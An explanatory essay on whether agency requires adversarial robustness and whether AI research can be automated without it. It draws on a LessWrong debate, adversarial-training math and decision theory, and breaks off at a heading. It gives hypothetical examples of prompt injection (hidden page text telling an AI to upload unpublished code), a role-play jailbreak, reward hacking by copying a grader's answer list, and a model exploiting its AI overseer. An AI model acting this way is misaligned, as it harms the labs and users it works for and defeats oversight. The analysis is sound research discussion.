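# Whether agency requires adversarial robustness, and whether AI research can be automated without it

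## What is the disagreement, and what do its terms mean?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an AI system to keep behaving acceptably on inputs chosen by something searching for a way to make it fail. Agency here means the capacity to pursue a goal over many steps in a changing environment, adjusting when obstacles appear. In mid-2025, a handful of people on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, disagreed about how the two are related. One argued that adversarial robustness is part of agency. Another replied that, even so, an AI might not need adversarial robustness to automate AI research and development (AI R&D), the work of designing, building and testing new AI systems.

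The answer matters for forecasting because many predictions of very fast AI progress begin with AI systems taking over AI research and each generation then helping to build the next. If automating that research requires adversarial robustness, a persistent weakness to manipulation is a reason to expect automation later. Otherwise, AI systems could transform the field while remaining easy to trick.

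### The exchange

*Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a debate between Tsvi and Abram, who both write about AI risk, on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities. Tsvi doubted that it was extremely likely within ten years. Abram had put the chance of a runaway, self-improving AI by 2029 at about 50%, and lowered it to about 30% during the conversation. Part of his case was that language models only need to keep improving at whatever drives AI research, and any abilities that lag can catch up afterwards. The disagreement about robustness began in the comments, and is in effect about whether robustness is one of the abilities that can catch up later.

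The disagreement began with a commenter, here called "the sceptic", who found Abram more persuasive than Tsvi but thought Tsvi had missed the best argument for doubt, which was that language models were very bad at agency. His examples were a failed attempt by Anthropic's model Claude to run a vending-machine business and slow progress at video games such as Pokémon. He called this his crux, meaning the point his view depended on. If competent agentic behaviour began to appear, he would accept short timelines with at least 75% confidence. He was much more tentative about AI research itself. He granted that none of his examples bore on it directly, and said only that he weakly suspected that serious research relies on agency and would eventually be limited by the lack of it.

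The sceptic was very probably Cole Wyeth. The sceptic mentions having offered the AI 2027 forecasting team a bet on task lengths, and Wyeth later conceded such a bet to Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of that team. The sceptic's comments also mention AIXI, an idealised agent invented by Marcus Hutter, who advises Wyeth as a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo.

A second commenter, "the questioner", asked the sceptic to define competent agentic behaviour in a way that did not depend on vision, motivation or adversarial robustness. The questioner attributed the failures at Pokémon to poor vision, since the models misread the screen, and those with the vending machine to poor motivation and robustness, since Claude made bad financial decisions more or less knowingly. The idea behind the request is that a system can have a skill and fail to use it. The sceptic had already noticed people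 increasingly explaining failures of agency as failures of alignment (the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers want), and he suspected that this might be an excuse.

The questioner also proposed testing models on messy software tasks that would take a skilled person a week and involve debugging and occasional questions to whoever set the task. The sceptic accepted a similar test and would change his mind if time horizons on realistic software work passed 8 to 16 hours. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, gives a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, in its *Research Update* (2025).

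The sceptic rejected the exclusion, writing that "Adversarial robustness is part of agency." The questioner replied that this might be so, but that robustness was not clearly required for automating AI R&D. The sceptic thought it was, because reasoning can defeat itself and an agent must not be fooled by the processes it starts or by other people's bad but convincing ideas. He added that even if agency does not strictly need adversarial robustness, an egregious failure of it very likely indicates that something deeper is missing or broken.

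The questioner then objected that the sceptic's meaning differed so much from the usual meaning of "adversarial robustness" that it would be better to drop the term and say, for instance, that "robust self-verification is required". The sceptic guessed that this was true, but he still saw a connection. He said that several distinct ideas were linked in his thinking through his analysis of joint AIXI, a variant of Hutter's agent in which he treats the agent's own actions as if an adversary had chosen them. He also noted that people who talk like this are often just conflating things. He did not believe that he was, but counted it as a small reason for doubt.

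The concession was partial and mostly about vocabulary. The questioner never denied that an automated researcher must catch its own mistakes. The remaining question was whether catching one's own mistakes and withstanding an attacker are the same ability, related abilities, or unrelated things that share a name.

The sceptic accepted a week of software work with a cooperative client as a test of agency. The test involves no attacker, so if he meant robustness against hostile outsiders, it leaves out part of what he took agency to be. It makes good sense if he meant not being fooled by one's own reasoning, because anyone who believes too easily that a bug is gone will do badly at long debugging. The second reading fits him better, although his remark about other people's convincing ideas shows that he also wanted some robustness against outsiders.

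### Three claims

The sceptic's side of the exchange contains three claims, and each can be true without the other two.

The constitutive claim is that adversarial robustness is part of what agency is, as balance is part of being able to ride a bicycle. This is largely a claim about a concept, so experiments bear on it only once people have agreed what "agency" should refer to.

The requirement claim is that an AI cannot automate AI R&D without adversarial robustness. This is an empirical claim, and a laboratory could refute it by automating AI R&D with systems that lack adversarial robustness. It follows from the constitutive claim only if automating AI research requires agency, which the sceptic had suggested only as a weak suspicion. Anyone who rejects that premise can accept his definition of agency and still deny the requirement claim. For example, people might supply the agency, by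 choosing the problems and discarding the failures, while the AI systems supply labour. The questioner's "maybe so" leaves room for this possibility.

The requirement claim could also be true while the constitutive claim is false. A laboratory might run thousands of agents that read public web pages, where one hijacked agent could ruin a month of experiments. Robustness would then be a condition of being allowed to do the job, as a licence is for a taxi driver, and would have nothing to do with the nature of agency. Something similar already happens in business, where the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes reliability and security concerns as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents. This is much stronger evidence about what customers will tolerate than about what the agents can do.

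The sceptic's fallback is the diagnostic claim, that a gross failure of robustness is evidence that some deeper ability is missing. On this view the failure is a symptom, like a fever. A fever is evidence of an infection but not part of what an infection is, and a feverish person can often still work. Because the claim is about what is likely, one capable system that falls for a silly trick does not refute it, but a whole population of such systems would. The absence of such failures does not show that the deeper ability is present, since a developer can remove the symptom by placing a filter in front of a model to catch known tricks.

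The questioner claimed only that robustness "isn't clearly required." This means that nobody has shown it to be required, which is weaker than saying that it isn't required.

### How much agency, and how much automation

Participants in the thread defined agency differently. One said that old-fashioned chess programs beat the best human players in the last century by searching through sequences of actions, and that this was enough agency to be frightening. He defined agency roughly as the ability to find a path of causes that steers the world into a small set of chosen states. The sceptic replied that agency at chess is not agency in the real world, which is why there are superhuman chess programs but no superhuman autonomous drones. The constitutive claim has little appeal on the chess definition, since a program can search brilliantly inside a fixed set of rules and never meet a misleading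 document. The definition used here includes a changing environment and obstacles, so it is closer to the sceptic's and allows a fairer test of his claim. It does not prove him right, because it leaves open whether a lie or a trap is an obstacle like any other.

Agency and robustness also come in degrees. People who fall for swindles are still agents, so the constitutive claim is plausible only in a graded form, in which a system that is easier to fool has less agency, other things equal.

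"Automating AI R&D" has an even wider range of meanings. In the narrowest sense, an AI writes the code for an experiment that a person has designed and will check. In a broader sense, an AI takes a question from a person and returns days later with a result. In the broadest sense, AI systems choose the questions, run the experiments and decide what to believe, with nobody reviewing the work. The case for the requirement claim is stronger in the broader senses, because the AI has to supply all the robustness itself when nobody reviews its work. When a competent person reads every result, that person can catch errors the AI missed, so the AI needs less robustness of its own.

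Abram's forecast shows why the degree matters. In his scenario, Tsvi's sceptical questions about creativity can stay unanswered for a while, because the AI systems need only search and combine existing human ideas, correctly but without originality, and turn them into working programs with little effort. He imagines a professor whose vision would take generations of graduate students thirty years to implement, and asks what happens when that work takes only a few weeks. Given that capability, he put the chance that people would create strongly superhuman AI within a few more years at 30%. People still direct the work in this scenario, so someone could accept the requirement claim for research without human supervision and still expect very fast progress by Abram's route.

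### The worst case, written down

Researchers in machine learning have a precise way to express adversarial robustness. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let x be an input, y the right answer to it, and L the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the loss small on average:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of L(θ, x, y)

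Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average. The attacker may alter x by some change δ, taken from a set Δ of permitted changes, and picks whichever does the most damage:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For a photograph, Δ might contain every change too faint for a person to notice. For text, Δ might contain every paragraph that an outsider could insert into a web page, and the plus sign then stands for inserting the paragraph rather than adding numbers.

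The two objectives can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a model mishandles one of a thousand phrasings of a request. Someone who tests it with phrasings drawn at random will see a failure rate of about 0.1%. Someone who can try all thousand and keep the one that works will see a failure rate of 100%. Good performance in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave under attack. "Robust" also has no clear meaning until someone specifies what the attacker may do, since a model can be robust to faint changes in a picture but fail when someone adds a sticker.

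The inner maximum in the formula stands for any process that finds the inputs on which the model does badly, and such a process needs neither ill will nor a mind. This is the best justification for the sceptic's wide use of the term. The questioner's complaint still holds, however, because the permitted changes in Δ can be entirely different for a criminal's search and for the system's own trial and error, and a system trained against one set of changes may have learned nothing about another.

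### Four sources of pressure

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory asks an AI research assistant to find out whether a new training method makes a small language model better at arithmetic. The assistant can read the web, write and run code, and start copies of itself to work on parts of the problem. Its failures can come from four sources.

One is altered inputs. The assistant downloads a public set of arithmetic problems in which an attacker has changed a few characters, in a way human readers can't see, so that the assistant's program misreads the numbers. The attacker exploits a flaw in how the assistant processes data, without arguing with it or giving it an order. The formula above fits this case most directly.

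Another is manipulation by others. The assistant opens a web page about the training method, and hidden text on the page tells any AI that reads it to upload the laboratory's unpublished code. This is a prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in material that an AI reads, meant to divert it from its user's task. Bengio and colleagues describe this as manipulation and link it to the ability that separates agents from earlier generative models, which is to act directly on connected systems. Manipulation can also work without an instruction. A blog post could waste the assistant's week with a persuasive but mistaken argument that the method works only at one setting. The sceptic had this kind of bad but convincing idea in mind.

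A third source is the assistant's own search, which involves no outsider. Suppose the training method is useless and the assistant tries 200 variants of it. Chance alone moves each measured score up or down, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single variant has about one chance in 300 of appearing to gain 2.7 points or more, but among 200 independent variants, the chance that at least one does is about one half. If the assistant reports the best variant without accounting for the other 199, it misleads itself even though each measurement was honest. Its search has selected, as an attacker would, the candidate on which the check gives the wrong verdict.

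Proofs can go wrong in the same way. The sceptic remarked that exotic counterexamples tend to turn up in wrong proofs, because a mathematician trying to derive a false result from true theorems is driven towards the unusual cases where the theorems do not quite apply. Abram reported that when he asked the language models of the time to prove a new theorem, they produced plausible-looking proofs containing a basic error, usually a step that assumed what was to be proved. The errors were harder to spot in newer versions. He thought training had biased the models so strongly towards giving users what they ask for that this overrode their good grasp of what a valid step is. These are one user's impressions from 2025, but they illustrate why checking has to improve as the search for convincing proofs improves.

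Robust self-verification means reliably rejecting one's own wrong results under this kind of pressure. How hard that is depends partly on how common correct results are. If half of the 200 variants really worked, the variant with the best score would probably be one that worked. But true discoveries are rare in most research worth doing, so the top results of a large search will include many flukes.

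The last source is a grader under optimisation. A grader is the test, program, model or person that scores an AI's work. Suppose a script scores the assistant by comparing its model's answers with a stored list, and the assistant finds the list and has its model copy from it. The model gets a perfect score, but this doesn't help answer the question about the training method. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well with a grader without doing the task the grader was meant to measure.

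An automatic score can miss part of a task even when nobody is exploiting the gap. METR had an AI agent attempt tasks from open-source software projects and compared automatic test results with human reviews of the code. People reviewed 15 of the agent's code changes by hand, and METR found that none could have been accepted without further work. The reviewers estimated that fixing a change would take a person 42 minutes on average, and 26 minutes even when the code had passed the tests. The sample is tiny and the model dates from early 2025, so these figures don't show what current models can do. They do show that automatic tests can miss necessary work, and an AI trained on such tests can improve its score without getting better at the work they miss.

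The own-search and grader cases differ in who is deceived. An assistant that reports a fluke believes it, or at any rate has no better information. When an assistant copies the answer list, it may understand the situation accurately while its supervisors do not. An assistant can therefore hack its reward while showing a great deal of agency, aimed at the score. Reward hacking becomes a failure of the assistant's own robustness when the assistant is the grader, for example when it must decide which of its copies have really finished their work. The sceptic's phrase about the processes an agent sets going covers this case. According to Bengio and colleagues, frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations.

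In what follows, resistance to attack means robustness against outside parties, whether they work through altered inputs or through manipulation.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Much of the public evidence on adversarial robustness concerns jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A successful jailbreak is usually not evidence against a model's agency. Suppose a user gets the research assistant to write a computer virus by pretending to be a security teacher. The assistant then plans the virus, tests it and fixes the bugs, so it is still pursuing a goal over many steps and correcting its course. The failure was in the developer's limit on which goals the assistant would take up, and an assistant with more agency would do more harm as a result.

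One could object that refusal is one of the assistant's own goals, so a user who jailbreaks it has talked it out of something it was pursuing. It is hard to say whether a trained refusal is a goal in that sense or just a habit, and the answer may differ between models. Until that is settled, a jailbreak is weak evidence in the argument about agency.

A prompt injection is a better candidate for a failure of agency itself. The user asked for a verdict on a training method, but a web page contained other instructions, and the assistant dropped the task. Instead of correcting course around this obstacle in its environment, it took up a stranger's goal, which looks like a failure under the definition of agency used here.

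An injection does not always make an assistant abandon its original task. The assistant may send the code to the attacker and then finish its report on arithmetic. This is a serious security breach, but the assistant has kept its assigned goal. An assistant that does abandon its task may still carry out the attacker's instructions with great skill, over many steps and around many obstacles. It has then kept every part of agency except commitment to its original goal. People who think agency includes holding on to a goal under pressure will side with the sceptic about this case, while those who think of agency as skill in reaching whatever goal is currently in force will see the injection as a security problem rather than a failure of agency.

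## Why might an agent need to be hard to fool?

The sceptic's case starts with the ways an agent can fool itself, even without an attacker. Anything that pursues a goal over many steps has to build on its own earlier conclusions, because it can't work everything out afresh each time. If it accepts bad conclusions too readily, thinking longer gives it more of them to build on. This is roughly what the sceptic meant by saying that reasoning can defeat itself, and he inferred that an agent has to be unable to fool itself.

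### How reasoning can defeat itself

He gave the argument in a few sentences, and this is a fuller version. An agent solves a hard problem largely by search. It produces candidates, such as plans, explanations of a bug or steps in a proof, and keeps the ones that pass some check. The check is imperfect, since an agent that could tell at once which ideas were sound would hardly need to search. Some unsound ideas therefore pass, and searching harder turns up more of them. An agent that has learnt what tends to pass will also produce them at a higher rate. Beyond some point, more thinking can make the agent's beliefs worse unless its checking improves too.

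Being easy to fool does more damage in long tasks. Suppose an agent relies on 20 intermediate conclusions, each with an independent 95% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. If each has a 99% chance, it is about 82%. The agent may recover from a wrong conclusion if it later notices that something doesn't fit and goes back. But an agent that is good at explaining away awkward results can also explain away the evidence of its mistake.

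The sceptic applied the same thought to processes that an agent starts. The process may be figurative, such as a line of thought. Someone who asks himself how a favourite theory could survive a bad result will usually find a way. The process may also be literal, as when the research assistant studying a training method for arithmetic tells a copy of itself to look for evidence that the method works. The copy will probably find some, and the assistant has to allow for having asked for only one side, as a judge allows for a barrister's partiality.

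Ideas from other people have also been selected, even when nobody is lying. People repeat the ideas that convince them, so widely circulated ideas are more convincing than average, and only partly because they are more often true. A participant in an earlier LessWrong discussion gave an extreme example, in which a genie hands over a 30,000-word book optimised to convince the reader that it solves a famous open problem. The reader will finish the book convinced, but this is no reason to think it contains a solution, because the genie would have made the book convincing whether or not it did.

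The sceptic's remark about wrong proofs is a special case in which one can see exactly why errors gather where they do. A familiar trick "proves" that 2 = 1. Take two equal numbers other than zero, a = b. Then:

- a² = ab (multiplying both sides by a)
- a² − b² = ab − b² (subtracting b² from both sides)
- (a − b)(a + b) = b(a − b) (factorising)
- a + b = b (cancelling a − b)
- 2b = b, and so 2 = 1 (since a = b)

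The cancelling step is wrong because a − b is zero, and a common factor can be cancelled only if it isn't zero. Someone who applied the rule to random numbers would almost never meet this exception. But anyone who derives 2 = 1 must meet it or one like it, because valid steps can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. More generally, if each rule in a proof fails only in rare cases, any derivation of a falsehood from truths must include at least one of those cases. How often a rule fails in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to how often it fails in proofs of surprising results. This problem can arise without an adversary, when a mathematician wants a false conjecture to be true or an AI system is rewarded for finished proofs.

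### Search against a fallible checker

The size of the effect depends on three numbers. Let b be the fraction of candidate ideas that are sound, s the fraction of sound ideas that the checker passes, and u the fraction of unsound ideas that it passes. Then

share of accepted ideas that are sound = b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·u)

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 ideas, 10 of them sound, and its checker passes 95% of the sound ones. The table shows the results for three values of u.

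| Unsound ideas that pass | Sound ideas accepted | Unsound ideas accepted | Share of accepted ideas that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 | 49.5 | about 16% |
| 50% | 9.5 | 495 | about 2% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | about 1 | about 91% |

Even with no pressure on a checker that is right 95% of the time, five out of six ideas it accepts are unsound, because unsound ideas are so much more common than sound ones. The 50% row is the sceptic's case, in which the checker is unchanged but the search now produces ideas with the flaws it misses. The agent ends up with about 500 accepted ideas, of which nine or ten are sound. For at least half of the accepted ideas to be sound, the checker has to let through fewer than about 1% of the unsound ones, and it has to maintain that rate on the ideas the search actually produces.

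A more capable agent may get better at producing sound ideas as well as at getting past its checker, and in the formula the first improvement can offset the second. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates are sound, the checker can pass half of the unsound ones and about 17% of the ideas it passes will still be sound, slightly more than at the start. So reasoning defeats itself if the search improves faster at passing the check than at finding sound ideas, but the sceptic gave no argument that this usually happens.

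A second check helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If each checker passes 95% of sound ideas and 5% of unsound ones, adding an independent second checker raises the share of passed ideas that are sound from 16% to about 78%. A second checker with the same blind spots adds nothing. An agent that asks a copy of itself for a second opinion probably gets a checker with most of the same blind spots, since the copy has learnt the same habits.

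The agent can also test ideas by running experiments. In the example, it would need about 60 experiments to find the sound ideas under ordinary checking, and about 500 once the search has learnt the checker's weaknesses. Running 500 experiments is feasible if each takes ten minutes on one computer, but impractical if each requires training a large model for a month. The agent therefore needs better judgement of its own when experiments take more time and computing power, and these requirements vary enormously within AI research. Experiments can also mislead the agent if the measurement has a flaw that the search can find.

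### Planners and their own scores

The same problem came up in another LessWrong discussion, this one about safety. The person who started it understood why a public chatbot has to be adversarially robust, since some of its 100 million users are trying to break it, but was puzzled about why a system's inner safeguards should need to be robust when nobody outside is attacking them. One reply was that the agent's own planner acts as the attacker.

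One argument assumes an agent with three components. A world model predicts the outcome of each plan, a value function scores how good that outcome is, and a planner searches for the plan with the highest score. Designers train the value function on examples, so it will misjudge some outcomes unlike those examples. If it gives a bad outcome an enormous score, the planner will choose a plan that is predicted to lead to that outcome. The planner picks the plan p that maximises V(p) + e(p), where V is the plan's real value and e is the error in the agent's estimate. Among a handful of plans, the winner usually has a high V. As the number of plans grows, the winner is increasingly likely to have been chosen because of a large e. James Smith and Robert Winkler named a version of this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006).

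The participants argued about an agent that is supposed to make diamonds but whose value function also counts a certain kind of fake as a diamond. Because the fakes cost far less to make, the highest-scoring plan is to make fakes. The designers will be unhappy with the result, even though the agent has done extremely well by its own standards. An error like this in what the agent values is a failure of alignment, because it makes the agent pursue something its designers didn't want, and the agent may do so with perfect competence. But suppose the error is in what the agent predicts. If it chooses a bridge design because its world model overrates the strength of an odd kind of joint, its bridge will fall down. Only prediction errors like this support the constitutive claim that an agent needs to be hard to fool, because only they make the agent fail by its own standards.

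Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that sensible agents don't plan like this. He imagined a mother who can choose between two kinds of child. One cares most about making plans that she would rate as hard-working. As he gets cleverer, he discovers quirks in how she rates plans and settles on meaningless scribbles and a tilt of the head, which his mental model of her rates at ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The other child cares about working hard. He also judges his plans, but only to help him get work done, so he has no reason to look for scribbles that he would mistakenly rate highly.

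On Turner's view, an agent also chooses what to think about. It considers a few plans, builds them from methods that have worked before, and avoids kinds of thinking it expects to mislead it. Similarly, a person who wants a good business plan doesn't hire someone to write the most convincing-looking plan possible. A commenter who shared Turner's view compared this with generating pictures of faces. Searching all possible images for the one that a face-detecting program rates highest may well produce a meaningless pattern that exploits the program. But the commenter expected that if 10,000 images came from a generator that had learnt to draw faces, the five rated highest would still be faces.

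Suppose a fraction q of the plans that an agent would naturally think of would fool its evaluator badly. Both sides can accept that considering far fewer than 1/q plans is fairly safe and that considering far more is not. If q is one in 10,000, an agent that considers ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of encountering such a plan, and one that considers 100,000 is almost certain to. The two sides disagree about how large q is. Turner's opponents thought that a clever planner trained on the value function's outputs would learn its quirks and be drawn towards them, which would make q large. Turner's supporters answered that training strengthens only what the agent has tried and been rewarded for, so it does not push the agent towards tricks it has never encountered.

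Developers face a practical version of this problem when they use one AI system to check another. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR AI, calls the checking system a helper. The main system is more likely to exploit its helper if training rewards it for the helper's approval, or if it has situational awareness, meaning it understands what it is and how people are training or monitoring it. The risk is lower when the main system pursues a goal that has little to do with the helper's output. The risk also depends on how capable the main system is and how much computing power it can spend on finding an exploit. This fits Turner's distinction, since the danger depends on the goal of the search as well as its strength.

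Turner agreed that the child who values hard work will go wrong if someone hostile controls what he sees, and that the child can make stupid mistakes unaided. He also accepted something close to the sceptic's worry, that in a mind with several drives, one drive may cause a plan to be framed in a way that appeals to another. For example, a taste for luxury may lead someone to consider buying a golden laptop and to focus on how the purchase will stimulate the economy and so help people. Turner identified this as motivated reasoning, and expected it to disappear in agents clever enough to settle their internal conflicts better. That seems optimistic, since clever people are often good at finding reasons for what they already want to do.

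The reply weakens the self-defeat argument but does not refute it. An agent can avoid fooling itself by avoiding cases where its judgement is poor, even if that judgement would fail under determined attack. But to avoid those cases it needs some idea of which they are, and this is a modest form of self-verification. One critic of Turner's essays pointed out that considering only two or three plans does not protect an agent in itself, because the result depends on how the agent arrived at those plans. The same critic thought that keeping to methods with a good record would improve safety for a while, but that people would eventually want very novel plans. Research is an obvious area where they would want them, and it is also where an agent's past experience is least useful for recognising cases where its judgement is poor.

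Caution of this kind is of little use against an outsider, because an agent decides where its own search goes but not what a stranger puts on a web page. Turner's agent could be reliable when working alone and still be fooled by a competent swindler, so his argument makes it easier to imagine an agent that verifies its own work robustly but can't resist attack. The sceptic's analysis of joint AIXI makes this harder to imagine, since it treats even the agent's own actions as adversarial.

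### People are agents, and people get fooled

Human beings are the obvious test for the constitutive claim. If being hard to fool is part of agency, people who fall for frauds, cults and bad arguments should be defective agents at best, even though human beings are the usual model of an agent.

The standard account in philosophy, which owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's essays from the 1960s onwards, ties agency to intentional action. On Davidson's version, an agent acts for reasons, which are beliefs and desires that cause the action in the right way. The beliefs don't have to be true. Davidson's *Agency* (1971) describes a man who spills a cup of coffee because he thinks it is tea and means to spill the tea. Spilling the coffee is still his act, which it would not be if somebody had jogged his hand. Likewise, the victim of an investment fraud is deceived,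 but she acts intentionally and for reasons when she reads the brochure, compares the returns, sells her shares and transfers the money. The fraud depends on her ability to do these things.

Philosophers who worry about manipulation usually describe the damage as a loss of autonomy, or self-government. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), holds that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions or adopts goals. Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann became fiercely devoted to her work in the ordinary way. Beth is more easy-going until their dean has her secretly brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Mele thinks Beth then lacks Ann's autonomy, but Beth clearly still acts, since she plans, writes and revises exactly as Ann does.

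An AI assistant that reads a prompt injection and then wholeheartedly pursues the attacker's goal is in something like Beth's position. On these accounts, the attacker has taken away its self-government, to whatever extent it had any, but left its agency intact. The sceptic could reply that by "agency" he meant competence at getting things done in the real world, not the thin sense in which a toddler reaching for a biscuit has agency. He could add that a person whom anyone can talk into anything will get little done. That is a fair reply, but it changes the claim, because competence comes in degrees and depends on the surroundings.

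Whether a person is hard enough to fool depends on their surroundings. Most adults can resist the salesmen, politicians and relatives they normally meet well enough. They distrust strangers who offer large returns, and feel uneasy when a clever argument reaches a conclusion that seems plainly wrong. In a LessWrong discussion about whether people have an equivalent of adversarial examples, one participant described this unease as a safety mechanism in which quick intuition and explicit reasoning check each other. The participant doubted that it would work against much stronger optimisation than other humans can apply, and cited cults and conspiracy theories as cases where even humans had got past it.

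If an AI system supplied that stronger pressure and talked people into frauds that no human swindler could have sold them, this would suggest that human resistance to persuasion is adapted to human persuaders. It would be strange to conclude that the victims had less agency than before, or that everyone lost some agency the day the system was created. An absolute version of the constitutive claim invites that conclusion, since any finite mind can probably be fooled by some input.

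This leaves a claim of degree, that an agent needs enough robustness for the pressures it will actually meet. *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post on the same family of forums, takes a similar view of engineering. Someone who builds a useful system among much more powerful optimisers must put a lot of extra effort into securing it, because otherwise they will turn it to their own ends. Among weaker optimisers, less security will do. The post is about what builders should do, and it treats usefulness and security as separate properties that require separate effort, which fits poorly with the view that security is part of being an agent.

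A claim of degree also risks being trivial. Good eyesight, a good memory and a bank account all help people pursue their goals in most surroundings, but nobody calls a bank account part of agency. One way to separate what agency consists of from what merely helps it is to imagine removing a trait completely. An agent with no self-verification would believe every conclusion that occurred to it, including that its first attempt had worked. It would never discover its mistakes, so it couldn't correct course, and it would fail the definition of agency used here in even the friendliest surroundings. An agent with no resistance to attack would obey any instruction it read, but in a workshop where it could read only what its user had written, it would be an excellent agent, able to run a month of experiments, repair its equipment and throw out its own bad results.

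The constitutive claim is therefore right that agency requires some minimum of self-verification, but wrong that it requires resistance to attack, unless agency means competence in all surroundings, including hostile ones. People sometimes use the word that way, and in that sense the workshop agent is limited. But its owner can manage this limitation by controlling what reaches the agent.

Families, banks and scientific journals do much to protect people from being fooled. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a flaw eleven years later. Kempe had fooled himself and his readers, but nobody concluded that he was incapable of mathematical research. If much of human robustness lies outside the individual, an AI researcher might also rely on supervisors, rival systems and experiments to catch its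 mistakes, and would then need less robustness of its own. But eleven years is a long time for an automated laboratory to build on a mistake, and a laboratory that works much faster than its supervisors will produce results faster than they can check them.

### When a failure is a symptom

None of this undermines the diagnostic claim, because that claim doesn't depend on what agency means. It requires only that systems with some deep defect fall for tricks more often than systems without it. The strength of a successful trick as evidence of the defect depends on how much more often this happens, and on how hard someone searched for the trick.

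Suppose that a defective system falls for any given trick one time in ten, a healthy one falls for it one time in a thousand, and the two kinds are equally likely before any test. If a system falls for the first trick tried, the chance that it is defective rises from 50% to about 99%. But if an attacker tries 5,000 different tricks and reports that at least one worked, the report barely changes the odds, because a defective system was virtually certain to fail at least once and a healthy one had a 99% chance of doing so. These numbers are invented and real tricks aren't independent of each other, but the point also applies to real attacks. The sceptic spoke of an egregious failure, and a failure can look egregious because the trick is silly. If a program found the trick after a week of searching, its silliness is much weaker evidence of a defect than it seems.

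It also matters what the deeper defect is supposed to be, and the sceptic didn't name one. An assistant that follows instructions on a web page may be bad at keeping track of who said what without being bad at spotting an invalid step in a proof. Optical illusions fool nearly everyone, every time, and they reveal something about how the visual system works, but they don't show that people see badly. Knowing that something is an illusion doesn't make it go away, though it does stop people from acting on it. Similarly, an AI system that can recognise its mistake is in better condition than one that defends it.

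An agent may sometimes fail at a task it has the ability to do. If the questioner was right about the vending-machine business, Claude could tell a bad discount from a good one, but training had left it too eager to please the customer. More training might fix the problem without adding any deeper ability. As the sceptic suspected, this kind of explanation becomes an excuse if the supposed ability never appears under any conditions. One can test it by asking the system to judge the same decision when no customer is pressing it. If it still recommends the discount, eagerness to please is a poor explanation.

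Researchers can test the diagnostic claim that being easy to fool is a symptom of a defect that matters for research. If this is right, systems that fall for simple tricks should also do worse than systems of similar general ability on long tasks where nobody is attacking them. If they do no worse, developers can treat manipulation as a separate problem. The most informative failures for this purpose are those that involve no attacker, because nobody searched for an input that would cause them. An example is an assistant that declares a bug fixed when its own test results show that it isn't.

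## What has been proved about agents facing adversarial inputs?

Several theorems about idealised agents bear on the constitutive claim that adversarial robustness is part of what agency is. Their implications depend heavily on whether an agent must do well on average or in the worst case.

### Average and worst-case standards

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is close to agency as defined here. In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible, and the total can't exceed 1. Its overall score is

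Υ(π) = the sum over μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and E is the set of all computable environments, roughly those whose behaviour a program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

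A worst-case standard, also called minimax, looks only at the environment where the agent does worst:

the minimum over μ in E of V(π, μ)

Suppose there are 100 environments with equal weights. An agent that gets a reward of 1 in 99 of them and 0 in the other scores 0.99 on average and 0 in the worst case. An agent that gets 0.1 in every environment scores 0.1 on both measures. The second agent ranks higher by worst-case score, though few people would call it the better agent.

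Legg and Hutter accept that an intelligent agent will sometimes fail. In one of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. An intelligent player will have settled on yes after a dozen rounds, but in the thirteenth the man will shoot anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. Confidence tricksters use a similar method when they pay small returns to win a victim's trust.

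If a worst-case standard allows any environment, every agent gets the same score. Some environments never give any reward, so every agent's lowest score is 0. Measuring regret, the gap between what an agent got and what the best possible agent would have got in the same environment, doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a vault gives a reward of 1 if the agent's first 20 moves match a secret code of zeros and ones, and otherwise gives nothing. There are about a million codes, so for any agent there is at least one code that it has no more than a one in a million chance of entering. Longer codes push worst-case regret as close to 1 as one likes for every agent, however capable. Adversarial robustness therefore separates better agents from worse ones only when there are limits on what the adversary may do, such as the set Δ in the formula for adversarial training.

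The weights in Legg and Hutter's average determine how much attackers matter. A program describing an attacker who knows one agent's weak points has to include those weak points, so it will be long. If it is 100 bits longer than the program for a similar friendly environment, the attacker's environment gets 2^100 times less weight. An attacker who simply tries one input after another has a shorter program and so gets more weight. The weights also depend on the reference machine, in effect the language the programs are written in. Bill Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), points out that a suitable choice of reference machine can make almost the whole score depend on any single environment. If that environment contained an attacker, the average would mostly measure resistance to attack.

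### AIXI and realisability

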